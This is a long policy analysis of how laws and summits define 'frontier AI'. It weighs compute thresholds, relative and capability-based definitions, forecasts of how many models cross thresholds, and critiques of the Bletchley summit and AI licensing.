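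McCandlish acknowledged that the lower threshold might affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, since the company believes it trains more efficiently. That makes the proposal more credible than one that would burden only rivals, although claiming to be more efficient is also good publicity. He also said that publishing the information put the company at a competitive disadvantage, which is why laboratories usually keep such figures secret.

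His statement applies only to "most" of the year's models. On the forum LessWrong, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) pointed to a clarification that the figures include training done after the main run. Vladimir Nesov replied that the statement was consistent with the company's largest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more than 10^26. If his guess is right, the threshold still covers the best models but misses those just behind them.

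A larger training run also does not guarantee a better model. Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP in training, the most of any known training run in Epoch AI's summary of its research. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, people who assessed it did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, and some suspected that xAI lacked its competitors' better algorithms. Those competitors had used a great deal of compute on experiments to find the best way to train, and the training figure for the final model does not include that compute.

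Defenders of compute thresholds can point out, as a partial reply, that many algorithmic improvements work better in larger training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives the hypothetical example of a technique that makes a small run 1.1 times as efficient and a very large one four times as efficient. If most improvements are like that, the developers with the most compute benefit most from them, and compute remains a fair way to rank models trained at about the same time. This doesn't justify leaving a threshold unchanged for years.

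Some in the industry would rather use a measure that also reflects better algorithms, such as pretraining loss, a model's prediction error before fine-tuning. Loss falls whether a developer adds compute or finds a better algorithm. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that laboratories use loss, among other measurements, to set limits that they would not cross until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. The next month Anthropic's chief science officer published the company's own figures in response, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan lists several drawbacks to basing a limit on loss, including that it does not reflect later training, where models learn much of what makes them useful, and that developers can forecast it but cannot measure it until training is under way.

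### Models built on other models

A developer can also get a powerful model without doing a large training run of its own. Suppose a company publishes the weights of a model trained with 8 × 10^25 FLOP, and someone else downloads them and trains the model with another 3 × 10^25. The total is above the 10^26 threshold, but neither party passed it alone.

Anderljung and colleagues suggested minimal requirements for openly releasing models trained with one or two orders of magnitude less compute than the threshold. For a threshold of 10^26, the requirements would cover models from 10^25 or even 10^24, including the Llama 3.1 model in the example above. By the end of 2023, no known model had passed 10^26, but 19 had passed 10^24, according to the database figures that Kumar and Manning (2025) used to test their forecasts in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*. Only openly released models would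 have had to meet the requirements, but the proposal is still much less simple than a single high threshold.

Another answer is to count all the compute. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a law firm's guide, explains that California's threshold counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. This settles how to add up the compute in the example. It does not help much if the second developer is anonymous or abroad, and it does not catch a small amount of extra training that gives a model a dangerous specialized skill without bringing the total near the threshold.

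Distillation raises a similar problem. A developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, which gives it much of the larger model's ability at a fraction of the cost. Maldonado argues in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* that, because of this and other ways of shrinking a model, the law may treat models with identical capabilities differently. She doesn't measure how much ability survives, which a regulator would need to know.

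Distillation is a manageable problem if the same company builds both models. The company will have had to assess the large model, and the results indicate what the small one might be able to do. A regulator could also count the large model's compute towards the small one. But a rival that distils someone else's model by collecting its answers may have no regulatory obligations, and the original developer might not know about it.

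### Compute spent on answering

The threshold also does not count the compute used to run a model after training, which can affect its abilities. Reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 and o3, work through a problem at length before they answer, and running the same model for longer can produce a better answer.

The extra computation some models do when answering has already made training compute harder to estimate. It breaks the usual relationship between training and performance, so Epoch AI did not use benchmark scores to estimate the training compute of o1 and o3. It guessed that both were above 10^25, since OpenAI probably built them on a model at least as capable as GPT-4o. It thought the smaller versions, such as o3-mini, were probably below that figure.

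Rules like California's count the reinforcement learning that developers use to teach models to reason, because it is a form of training, but they don't count the compute used to answer users. Developers couldn't include that compute in a calculation before training because they don't know how much customers will use. A regulator concerned about its effect has to test the finished model with ample compute for each answer.

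### How many models the threshold catches

A fixed threshold can also catch too many models. Epoch AI's list of large models includes only two with estimates above 10^26: Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Claude Opus 4, at 1.5 × 10^26. Epoch labels the Claude Opus 4 estimate speculative, with a likely range starting at half the threshold. The list stops in mid-2025, and forecasters expected the number of models above the threshold to grow quickly after that.

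Kumar and Manning projected how much compute the world would devote to AI, how much of that would go into training, and how developers would divide it between large and small models. The table shows their median forecasts for the total number of models released by the end of each year, with 90% intervals in brackets.

| End of year | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP | Above 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
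| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 0 (0–0) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 2 (0–5) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 10 (1–20) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 27 (9–56) |

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) reaches similar results with a different method. It projects about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 (10 in its conservative scenario and 80 in its aggressive one) and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Both teams counted only notable models, such as highly cited or widely used ones, so the true totals could be higher.

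The forecasts may also be too high. Both assume that developers will keep increasing the size of their training runs at about the past rate, which Epoch AI puts at roughly fivefold a year for leading language models. But in September 2026, Epoch's published summary still listed Grok 4, from more than a year earlier, as the largest known run. Developers may have stopped disclosing their figures. However, McCandlish's statement suggests that at least one leading company has been making gains in other ways, and he said that outsiders generally overestimated how much compute Anthropic used.

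Kumar and Manning also tried a moving threshold. A rule for every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest run so far would cover about 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, with no upward trend. Epoch AI uses a moving measure for its own research. Its *Data on AI Models* defines a frontier model as one that was in the top ten by training compute when it came out. A moving threshold keeps the category small, but it has the same problem as other relative definitions, since one enormous training run by a competitor could release everyone else from their obligations.

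The objections to a fixed threshold therefore call for opposite changes. To catch every model with a given level of ability, regulators would have to lower the threshold as algorithms improve, but to regulate only a handful of leading developers, they would have to raise it as training runs grow. A dispute in late 2026 reflected this conflict. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that Sacks, a former adviser on AI to the Trump administration, thought a threshold of 10^25 could burden smaller developers and help their richer competitors. He put leading models at about 10^27, a hundred times higher. Anthropic wanted the 10^25 threshold because it thought higher ones were missing capable models, which could be true even if Sacks was right about the burden.

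### A first filter or a measure of risk

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler made the best-known case for compute thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). In Kumar and Manning's summary of the paper, compute works as an initial filter that picks out general-purpose models that might be risky, so that regulators can look at them more closely. Heim and Koessler considered several alternatives, including risk estimates, capability tests, and "effective compute", which adjusts the figure for better algorithms. They accepted that compute is an imperfect proxy for risk and did not want regulators to decide what a developer must do based on compute alone.

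Sara Hooker, who led Cohere For AI at the time and had co-written the July 2023 paper, was much more sceptical. In a 2024 essay on the limits of compute thresholds, she called the thresholds governments had implemented shortsighted and likely to fail to reduce risk. She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly, and that people who rely on a threshold overestimate their ability to predict which abilities will appear at which scale.

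Neither side thinks that 10^26 operations marks the point where models become dangerous. They disagree about how useful a poor proxy is. A threshold that catches too many models does little harm if it triggers only a form and some tests. Missing a dangerous model is worse because no later step corrects the mistake, and on this point the evidence from 2026 favours Hooker. Regulators can reduce the problem by lowering the threshold, which would mean more paperwork for harmless models, or by adding a capability test for models that developers have already built.

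How good the number has to be also depends on the consequences for a company that crosses it. Biden's interim rule mainly required companies to report information, which is close to the use Heim and Koessler intended. Anderljung and colleagues had also considered requiring a licence to develop a frontier model. If 10^26 had decided who needed one, a figure that its proponents had offered as an example could have delayed a company by months or led it to abandon a model.

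## Do the three kinds of definition pick out the same models?

In the summer of 2023, before the Bletchley summit and Biden's executive order, two Washington think tanks, CNAS and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), held workshops on how a law might define frontier AI. Participants came from universities, civil society and industry, and some doubted that frontier AI needed its own rules. Microsoft and OpenAI staff gave technical advice.

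Toner and Fist published the main lessons as their own views, not the group's. Helen Toner was CSET's director of strategy and an unpaid member of OpenAI's non-profit board. Tim Fist was the CNAS researcher who had pointed out how few models the White House commitments covered.

### The cutting edge or a level of risk

Toner and Fist found that people used "frontier AI" both for models at or beyond the cutting edge and for any model above a certain level of risk. They thought the first use was closer to the ordinary meaning of "frontier". If the definition used a fixed level of risk, the category would gradually fill with models far behind the state of the art as the field advanced. But risk was the reason for regulating these models, so it was tempting to include it in the definition, as Anderljung and colleagues had done.

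They also distinguished a "thin" frontier from a "thick" one. A thin frontier includes only models with unprecedented abilities or scale, while a thick one also includes some models behind the leader. Both move as the field advances. The thickness is a matter of choice. The Frontier Model Forum chose a 12-month delay, and Kumar and Manning tried a cutoff of a tenth of the compute of the largest training run. Epoch AI counts the top five models by training compute in its database documentation but the top ten elsewhere.

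Toner and Fist preferred the cutting-edge definition, which they considered the most feasible basis for regulation. They thought the main difficulty with increasingly advanced general-purpose models was that nobody knew what the next ones would be able to do, so rules should help governments see what was happening at the cutting edge. They suggested a register in which developers would report the compute, training data, test results and security of planned and finished models. They considered licences and compulsory safety tests premature, partly because experts had not agreed on which tests to run.

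This is a good argument for a reporting rule, since governments know least about the newest models, but a weaker one for a rule meant to control a dangerous model for years. Toner and Fist accepted that governments would probably also have to manage the risks of older and narrow models, perhaps under separate rules.

They liked compute thresholds but did not want to rely on them alone. If strict duties depended on a number, developers would look for creative ways to count. American financial institutions have to report transactions above $10,000, so some customers split large payments into smaller ones. Participants suggested other criteria that a regulator could combine with compute:

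- scores on benchmarks, either general ones or tests for dangerous abilities;
- the cost of development in money or energy;
- how far society has come to depend on the model, measured for example by its number of users, as the EU does for very large online platforms.

Toner and Fist thought none of these measures was perfect. Benchmark scores and user numbers exist only after a developer has built the model, and a popular but weak chatbot could have more users than a dangerous specialist tool. Cost is available earlier, but it falls as chips and algorithms improve.

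A regulator could set a high compute threshold and use the other criteria to add models below it, or it could cover many models and let companies earn exemptions. American copyright law similarly exempts online services from liability if they behave responsibly, for instance by removing pirated material when the owner complains.

### Nine cases

*A Frugal AI Framework for India* (November 2026) still found no agreed definition, and it lists the opinion that "frontier AI" is hype among the rival views. The table applies one definition of each kind to the same models. The relative test is the British one, which is whether a general-purpose model matches or exceeds the best models of the date shown. The capability test comes from the July 2023 white paper, and the compute test is a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. "Est." marks a verdict that rests on an estimate or inference.

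| Date | Model | Relative | Capability-based | Compute-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 2023 | GPT-4 | Yes | Probably not (est.) | No (est.) |
| Nov 2023 | Llama 2 | No | Probably not (est.) | No |
| Nov 2023 | DALL-E 3 | No | No | No (est.) |
| Nov 2023 | AlphaFold | No | No | No (est.) |
| Late 2026 | GPT-4 | No | Probably not (est.) | No (est.) |
| Late 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | Yes | Yes (est.) | Probably (est.) |
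| Late 2026 | Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model | No, but close | Unclear | Probably not (est.) |
| Late 2026 | A small model distilled from a leading one | No | Unclear | No (est.) |
| Late 2026 | An unreleased model better than any public one | Yes | Unknown | Unknown |

In November 2023, the relative definition was the only one that any of these four models met. GPT-4 met it because it was itself the standard for comparison. It probably failed the capability test, since *Frontier AI capabilities and risks*, the British discussion paper, said that models of its generation gave limited help with cyberattacks and still had limited impact on biological and chemical security. Epoch AI rates its estimate of GPT-4's training compute as low-precision, but even a large error would be unlikely to take the model past 10^26 operations. A threshold of 10^25 would include it.

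Llama 2 is the easiest case because Meta published enough to calculate its training compute in two ways. For the largest version, Epoch AI gets about 7.7 × 10^23 FLOP from chip running time and 8.4 × 10^23 from the model's size and the amount of training text. Both figures are less than a hundredth of the threshold. Llama 2 would be too small even if the frontier included models trained with a tenth of GPT-4's compute.

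Two relative definitions can disagree about the same model, such as DALL-E 3. The White House clause would have covered it if it beat other image generators, while the British discussion paper left it out because it was too narrow. The White House had a practical reason to include image generators, since one of the pledges was to mark AI-generated images. Epoch AI once thought several image and video generators might be near the frontier in compute, but by mid-2025 it had identified no image model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP.

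AlphaFold fails all three tests, mainly because it is narrow. But it could qualify under the Bletchley Declaration, which included relevant narrow AI that could cause harm. The discussion paper warned that specialized biology tools could already help engineer biological agents with desired combinations of properties, and that general-purpose models could make those tools easier to use. Toner and Fist left open whether narrow models count as frontier AI.

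By late 2026, GPT-4 was far from the frontier. The largest data center in December 2025 could do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs each month (Lee, 2025). But GPT-4 still counts as frontier AI if "today's most advanced models" means those of November 2023.

Claude Fable 5.2 is the model most likely to meet all three kinds of definition. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026) lists it with GPT-6.2 Astra at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Neither model met the standard Epoch expects of its own employees on real work tasks, but a relative definition only requires a model to match its competitors. The judgment that Fable 5.2 meets the capability definition is based on Anthropic's cautious decision about the previous version's help with known weapons. The judgment that it meets the compute definition is based on an outsider's guess, because Anthropic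 has not said which of its 2026 models used more than 10^26 FLOP.

The definitions differ most on Kimi K3. Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, released the model in July 2026 and ranked it behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3 beats Claude Fable 5 in Frontend Code Arena* (2026). It beat every other model in Moonshot's own tests, including Claude Opus 4.8. A strict relative definition excludes it, but the Forum's 12-month rule probably includes it.

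Its dangerous abilities are harder to judge. The Decoder reports that an independent British test found its cyber skills far behind those of the leading models. Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, thought its benchmark scores overstated its practical performance. But Epoch AI's *Data Insights* (2026) found that the best open-weight model on Epoch's cyber index, the Chinese GLM-5.3, was only six to seven months behind closed models. If that gap holds, a dangerous cyber ability in a closed model could appear in a downloadable one about half a year later. By then better closed models would probably exist, so the British definition would exclude the downloadable one.

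Moonshot has not published Kimi K3's training compute, but its design allows a rough calculation. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) gives the model 2.8 trillion parameters, divided into 896 "experts" of which only 16 are active at a time. If nearly all the parameters sit in the experts, about 50 billion are active for each token. The usual formula then gives:

6 × (5 × 10^10) × tokens = 10^26, so tokens ≈ 3.3 × 10^14

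Moonshot would have needed about 330 trillion tokens to reach the threshold, over 20 times as many as Meta used for Llama 3.1. Even if the true number of active parameters were twice as high as assumed, the main training run would almost certainly fall below the threshold. This calculation excludes later training, which could add a lot of compute.

A distilled model is probably below the threshold because it is small. Whether it is dangerous depends on which of the larger model's abilities it keeps. The Decoder suggests that Kimi K3's uneven skills may be a sign of distillation. If so, a distilled model can score near the frontier on popular tests without inheriting the larger model's most dangerous abilities, though one case is slim evidence for a general rule.

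Unreleased models are a problem mainly for outsiders. A developer knows how much compute its model used and can test its abilities, but Epoch AI can count only models that companies have revealed. Outsiders can't work out the compute from better performance either. Transformer notes that each GPT model before GPT-5 was roughly 100 times larger than the last, and that GPT-5 broke the pattern. Unreleased models also affect whether other models meet the relative definition. If "today's most advanced models" includes secret ones, Claude Fable 5.2 might not match the best, and nobody outside the company with the secret model could tell.

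### Four hypothetical futures

Suppose nobody ever builds a better AI model than today's best. Under a definition that requires a model to exceed the best existing ones, such as the White House's, no new model would ever qualify, however dangerous. Under the British "match or exceed" definition, the leading model would stay in the category forever, and every developer that caught up would join it. After ten years the frontier could consist of hundreds of models that everyone understood well. Both results are odd, because the frontier is supposed to be where the unknown is. Under a capability-based definition, a model's status would stay the same every year, which is reasonable if the danger has not changed. A compute threshold would gradually cover more models as chips became cheaper, although none of them could do anything new.

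Now suppose that a model tops every benchmark, but years of testing show that it cannot help anyone build a weapon or attack a computer system. The relative definition still covers it, and so does the compute threshold if the training run was large enough. Only the capability-based definition excludes it. How much this matters depends on the rule. Having to register the model does the company little harm, and people know the model is harmless only because someone tested it. The company would have a much stronger complaint if it had to wait a year for a licence.

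The relative definition does worst when an old model stays dangerous. If a model with public weights can guide a beginner through making a pathogen, it can still do so five years later, when much better models exist and it is no longer at the frontier. A thick frontier would only delay its removal from the category. A compute threshold would cover the model if its developer had used enough compute, but would never have covered it if it had been trained as efficiently as Kimi K3 may have been. The capability-based definition covers it for as long as it remains dangerous.

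In the last case, society's defences improve. Every company that makes DNA to order screens its customers, and hospitals can detect and treat new diseases quickly, so the same model now adds little risk. Anderljung and colleagues would no longer count its ability as dangerous, while the relative and compute-based definitions would still cover the model. That makes the capability-based answer the sensible one, but it would also make a developer's legal duties depend on how careful DNA companies were. The duties would return if those companies became careless.

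It would also be hard to tell when defences had improved enough. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that American adults were no more likely to face cyber incidents than when Claude Fable 5 launched. Defences may be keeping up, or few criminals may be using such models yet, or the figures may miss attacks on companies. A regulator would have to decide which explanation was right before it could say whether a model was still dangerous.

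### What the law asks of a definition

*Defining the scope of AI regulations* (Schuett, 2019) argues that legislators should not use the term "AI" to set the scope of a rule, and derives six criteria for legal definitions from European and American law. Five match the list that Anderljung and colleagues gave: a definition should cover neither too much nor too little, and be precise, understandable and flexible. The sixth is that it should be practicable, meaning that people can apply it with little effort and the information they normally have. *Concepts in advanced AI governance* also mentions being able to apply a definition in advance.

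Schuett graded existing definitions of AI with answers such as "yes", "no" and "debatable", and admitted that the grades were subjective. The same is true of these:

| Requirement | Relative | Capability-based | Fixed compute threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does not cover too much | Debatable | Yes, in theory | Debatable |
| Does not cover too little | No | Yes, in theory | No |
| Precise | No | No | Yes |
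| Understandable | Yes | Yes | Debatable |
| Practicable | Debatable | No | Yes, for developers |
| Flexible | Yes | Yes | No |
| Applicable before training | Debatable | No | Yes |

The capability-based definition covers the right models only if someone can identify which ones are dangerous. The relative definition is also hard to apply. Epoch AI gives GPT-5 Pro, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, all released in the last three months of 2025, scores between 150.25 and 152.88 on its index. Their margins of error overlap, so the index cannot show which is the most capable. Before training a model, a developer can usually say that it is aiming for the frontier, but not whether it will get there or what a competitor will release in the meantime.

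Compute-based definitions arguably have the least serious of these weaknesses. A legislature can correct an outdated number, and Schuett treats flexibility and practicability as good legislative practice. Courts, however, can strike down a vague law. The US Supreme Court held in 1926 that a law violates due process if people "of common intelligence must necessarily guess at its meaning".

A compute threshold usually begins as a judgement about where the frontier is, then stays fixed while the frontier moves, and an outdated threshold can still do harm. In the 1990s, American export controls defined a high-performance computer by a speed that ordinary machines soon reached. Officials had to raise the threshold six times within a decade, and eventually the unit of measurement stopped being useful. AI thresholds are ageing in a similar way. In early 2025, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations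 for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) placed 10^26 above the frontier, 10^25 at it and 10^24 below it.

Precision also helps people who want to avoid a rule. The Outer Space Treaty banned nuclear weapons "in orbit", and the Soviet Union developed a system that would carry them through space for less than a full orbit. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) accepts that compute thresholds have such gaps but proposes repairing the gaps and keeping the thresholds, mainly because thresholds make it easy to identify potentially dangerous systems early.

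### Combining the tests

If each definition fails in some cases, a law can use more than one. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, by the Institute for Law & AI, a research organization, examines how to do this. It describes compute as a stand-in for capability, which is itself a stand-in for risk. Each step adds room for error, especially once companies have a reason to keep their compute numbers down.

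How a law combines its tests matters as much as which tests it uses. The institute's best example is SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. The May 2024 version covered a model if its training used more than 10^26 operations *or* if its developer could reasonably expect it to perform as well as a 2024 model trained with that much, so it could include efficient models below the compute threshold. The final version covered a new model only if its training used more than 10^26 operations *and* cost over $100 million, which excluded cheaper models.

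The May version would probably cover Kimi K3, which the compute threshold alone would probably miss. But it relied on a comparison that was hard to make, because no public model from 2024 is known to have passed 10^26 operations. Regulators would have had to estimate how such a model would have performed.

The final version of the bill would have covered fewer models as computing became cheaper. Suppose that 10^26 operations cost $100 million. If the price then halved, a training run would need 2 × 10^26 operations to cost $100 million, so the effective compute threshold would double without any change to the law. The bill let a state agency adjust the compute figure, but only legislators could change the $100 million.

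The institute also considers an "epistemic" test, based on how well regulators understand a model. American chemical law works this way, treating a substance as new if it is missing from a government list of those that companies make or have made. Applied to AI, the test would drop a model from the category once regulators knew it well, even if progress had stopped. GPT-4 would have left the category long ago, and an unreleased model would be in it from the start. But it is hard to decide when anyone understands a model well enough, since users have found important abilities months after a release. On its own, the test would also drop a well-understood model that was still dangerous.

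Most of these combinations need a regulator that can update them, and updates take time in the United States. *Defining "Frontier AI"* (Van Arsdale and Frazier, 2023) cites estimates that an agency takes between six months and more than four years to make a rule. The Food and Drug Administration's average is 3.5 years, only slightly less than the time between GPT-4 and Claude Fable 5.2. Smaller changes can be faster, and agencies can skip the usual public consultation for good cause. One agency did so for decades to set weekly limits on sales of farm produce, because it could not predict the market and the weather a month ahead. An AI regulator could make a similar argument about new models.

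## Whom did the focus on frontier AI serve, and what did it leave out?

All three kinds of definition leave out most of the AI that people encounter at work, at the bank or when dealing with the police. Critics of the British summit thought this suited the companies that built the leading models, since those companies had popularized the word "frontier" and helped to define it. Some feared that rules based on the category would protect those companies from competition, and others objected to the word itself.

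### Who was in the room

Jack Stilgoe argued in July 2023 that the summit was a chance for Britain to lead on regulation. When the government published the agenda for the opening day in October, he wrote that it had "let the AI industry set the agenda", as Nerlich reported on Making Science Public. His claim that OpenAI coined the term "frontier AI" was doubtful, but many others shared his complaint about the industry's influence.

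On 30 October more than 100 organizations, academics and campaigners published an open letter to Rishi Sunak. Connected by Data, a campaign for public control over data, had organized it with the Trades Union Congress (TUC) and the Open Rights Group. The signatories included Amnesty International, the American union federation AFL-CIO, Mozilla and the AI Now Institute. They wrote that the summit had "marginalised" the workers and communities most affected by AI, and they asked to take part on equal terms. According to Cantwell-Corn (2023), in *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”*, they called the summit a closed-door event about the remote risks of systems "built by the very same corporations who now seek to shape the rules". A TUC official said that it "shouldn't just be tech bros and politicians" who shape the future of AI.

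Sunak interviewed Elon Musk for nearly an hour, and Helen Margetts, who studies the internet and society at Oxford, said she was uncomfortable seeing a national leader put questions to "a tech mogul" (Science in Parliament's *The UK AI Safety Summit a ‘historic moment or largely symbolic’* (2024)). Her Oxford colleague Felipe Thomaz thought the agreement might benefit the largest companies.

The authorship of the two founding papers is stronger evidence for the critics than an awkward interview. The May 2023 paper on testing had 21 authors, 13 of whom worked for AI companies. The July paper on regulation had 24, eight of whom listed an AI company as an affiliation. The British taskforce's definition and Biden's executive order soon used nearly the same wording as the July paper.

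That is good evidence that the companies influenced the vocabulary, but weaker evidence that they got the policy they wanted. Anderljung and colleagues argued that self-regulation was unlikely to be enough and that governments might need to fine or license AI developers, including the companies that employed a third of the paper's authors. Some of the same researchers repeated the point in Lawfare after OpenAI's board crisis of November 2023, which they saw as a sign of how badly companies govern themselves.

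They had also foreseen the problem that Stilgoe described. Regulators of a new technology need expertise, and private companies have most of it, so the rules may favour industry "to the detriment of society". They proposed designing institutions that could resist private interests, and getting detailed advice from academics and civil society before implementing anything.

The UK government's *AI Safety Summit summary of pre-summit engagement* says that officials "engaged extensively" with frontier AI companies, other countries and international bodies, and that some of the most important insights came from academics, charities and small firms. Some critics were also involved. Stilgoe took part in the summit. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist and prominent opponent of licensing, was one of eight experts who commented on the government's discussion paper, *Frontier AI capabilities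 and risks*. Marietje Schaake, who led the session on society, signed a statement against tight corporate control of AI.

But commenting on a paper gives a group much less influence than choosing its subject. The free-expression group ARTICLE 19 wrote in *UK AI safety must start with protecting human rights at home* that only "a very few selected representatives" of civil society were at the summit. The plan for testing new models, agreed on the second day, named governments and developers but no union or campaign group. In a joint statement on the summit, campaigners including the AI Now Institute warned that treating a narrow part of the industry as the main experts on AI risk would concentrate power further and produce rules "not fit for purpose".

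*Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* (2023), published soon after the summit, calls the companies' involvement a boon, because rules are unlikely to work without the support of the people who run the companies, but also a barrier to dealing with near-term harms. The practical argument for including them seems about right for a meeting about testing unreleased models, which no one could do without the developers' permission, but it is a poor reason for letting them help decide which risks took priority.

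The agenda grew a little broader in the last week of October, and after reading the Bletchley Declaration, Stilgoe said he was "pleasantly surprised" by its range of risks, according to The Oxford Scientist's *The UK AI Safety Summit brings consensus on risks*. It is hard to know from outside whether the campaigners caused the change or officials had already planned it.

### Harms that did not need a frontier model

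The signatories of the letter to Sunak listed harms they said people already suffered: software that gets workers fired, lenders who profile applicants by identity or postcode, biometric surveillance, and predictive policing that researchers had discredited. None of these requires a model near the frontier. Noel Sharkey, an emeritus professor of AI at Sheffield, had raised similar concerns about AI in policing, job interviews and airport surveillance. He thought looking for risks that might never exist "distracts from the fundamental problems".

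Some of this criticism was specific to Britain. The Open Rights Group pointed out that UK public bodies were already using AI in ways that exposed people to error and bias, and ARTICLE 19 called on the host government to roll back its own mass surveillance. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body, said there was a decade of evidence on harms such as discrimination and lapses in privacy and security, and that the first step should be to enforce existing laws. As the summit closed, the chair of the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, which had identified 12 challenges for AI governance in August, asked for the same urgency on near-term problems (*Bletchley Park AI summit SITC Chair comment*, 2023).

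The UK government had said in September that other international bodies and its own domestic policy were dealing with those harms, and that the summit should not duplicate their work. Among researchers who favoured frontier regulation, Anderljung and colleagues wanted it to be "one part of a broader policy portfolio" and wrote that governments should urgently address the risks of existing systems. Toner and Fist wrote that such rules would tackle "only a small fraction" of the policy challenges of AI, noting that discrimination, disinformation and job losses do not mainly come from the most advanced systems.

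These disclaimers are sincere and fairly clear, but they don't quite answer the objection. The critics mostly accepted that frontier AI was a small part of the subject. They asked why it got the world's first AI safety summit, with a prime minister and about 150 guests, while the rest was left to existing processes. A government can reply that a new and neglected problem needs a push more than a familiar one does. That reply depends on the existing processes working, and ministers had not said which of them would deal with job losses.

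The stronger claim, that talk of catastrophe drained attention from present harms, is difficult to test. Someone would have to show, for example, that a rule on hiring software stalled because officials were focused on the risk of biological weapons. The letter's signatories showed only that the summit's agenda was narrow. There is better evidence that ideas about catastrophe became more influential. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and traced these ideas into European and Californian policy. They describe concerns that once belonged to science fiction and now shape debate among technologists, campaigners and politicians, although the underlying claim that AI could escape human control remains "highly contested".

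It is also risky to guess people's interests from the risks they stress. *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and Lajoie, argues that talk of extinction distracts from today's problems, and Blaise Agüera y Arcas is a vice president at Google. A company might like talk of distant catastrophe because it makes its product sound powerful, but it might equally prefer that governments ignore catastrophe, because the case for licences is based on that risk.

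In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Anticipatory AI Ethics*, the philosopher Seth Lazar defends work on future AI against charges that it feeds hype, neglects present harms and makes bad predictions. He would limit speculation to futures that people can reasonably understand from what they know now about AI and the societies that will use it. By that standard, some of the 2023 agenda has held up well. Leading models can now build working cyberattacks, though Stilgoe had called the risks under discussion "mostly imaginary". The evidence on biological weapons is more mixed, and the cyberattack risk doesn't make biased loan decisions any less harmful.

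### Licences, incumbents and open models

Licensing alarmed people more than any other proposal. Sam Altman had asked Congress for it in May 2023, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, soon took a similar position, according to Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers*. People tend to suspect that industry leaders who ask for licensing expect to receive the licenses.

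Narayanan and his Princeton colleague Sayash Kapoor made that case on 10 June, almost a month before Anderljung and colleagues published their paper. In *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, published in AI as Normal Technology, they argued that malicious developers would ignore the requirement and that falling costs would soon leave too many capable developers to police. Training an image classifier to the same standard had become 44 times cheaper between 2012 and 2019. They estimated that Falcon, one of the best open language models of the time, had cost less than $1 million to train.

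That estimate is based on 384 chips running for 60 days, rented at $1.44 to $4.10 per chip per hour. That makes about 553,000 chip-hours, which would cost $0.8 million at the lowest price and $2.3 million at the highest, so the claim holds only for a developer who got a low price. Even the higher figure is a small fraction of the roughly $100 million that Anderljung and colleagues associated with their example threshold.

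Narayanan and Kapoor expected licensing to leave a handful of companies in charge of the best models, with several bad effects. If thousands of apps relied on one model, a single security flaw would affect all of them. If every employer screened applicants with the same software, a person it rejected once might be rejected everywhere. The few providers would influence what people could say and perhaps what they believed. The companies would also gain still more weight in policy debates, because they could dismiss their critics as uninformed outsiders.

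Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the teaching and research group fast.ai, had given feedback on the ideas in the July paper, and he published a critical response four days after it appeared. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, Howard (2023) says he thinks a general-purpose model, like a computer or a pen, cannot be made incapable of causing harm. He expects that a regulator who insists on safety will therefore push developers to offer a restricted service, such as a chatbot, and keep the full model to themselves. People inside those companies would then have something far more powerful than anyone outside could use, and they could use it to build the next model faster. If AI became as powerful as the July paper warned it might, everyone who wanted power would try to get access, by spending $100 million on a model of their own, by theft or bribery, or by getting a job at a developer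 or in the office that issued the licences.

He proposed regulating how people use AI instead. Anyone who caused harm would be liable for it, companies would have to disclose when they connected AI to sensitive infrastructure, and governments would secure dangerous equipment such as DNA printers. He argued that developing a model cannot itself be harmful, because a model does nothing until someone uses it.

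That last step is the weakest. Anderljung and colleagues had pointed out that thieves can take a model before its release, and that developers use their models internally and test them on small groups long before the public sees them. Liability also does little to deter a person who plans a massacre. The two sides agreed on securing DNA equipment, since the July paper asked DNA companies to screen orders. Anderljung and colleagues also conceded part of Howard's larger point, writing that if millions of people could one day afford to build frontier models, governments might have to concentrate more on how people use them.

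Howard, Kapoor and Narayanan all argued that developers could easily evade a licence and that licensing would give big companies a monopoly. These claims are in tension, because a licence that is easy to evade cannot give anyone a monopoly. Howard thought that volunteers could pool their gaming computers to train a model, which would leave the big companies with plenty of rivals. But both claims can be partly true, because a licence would stop a university or a law-abiding start-up while missing a criminal group, which would be the worst outcome.

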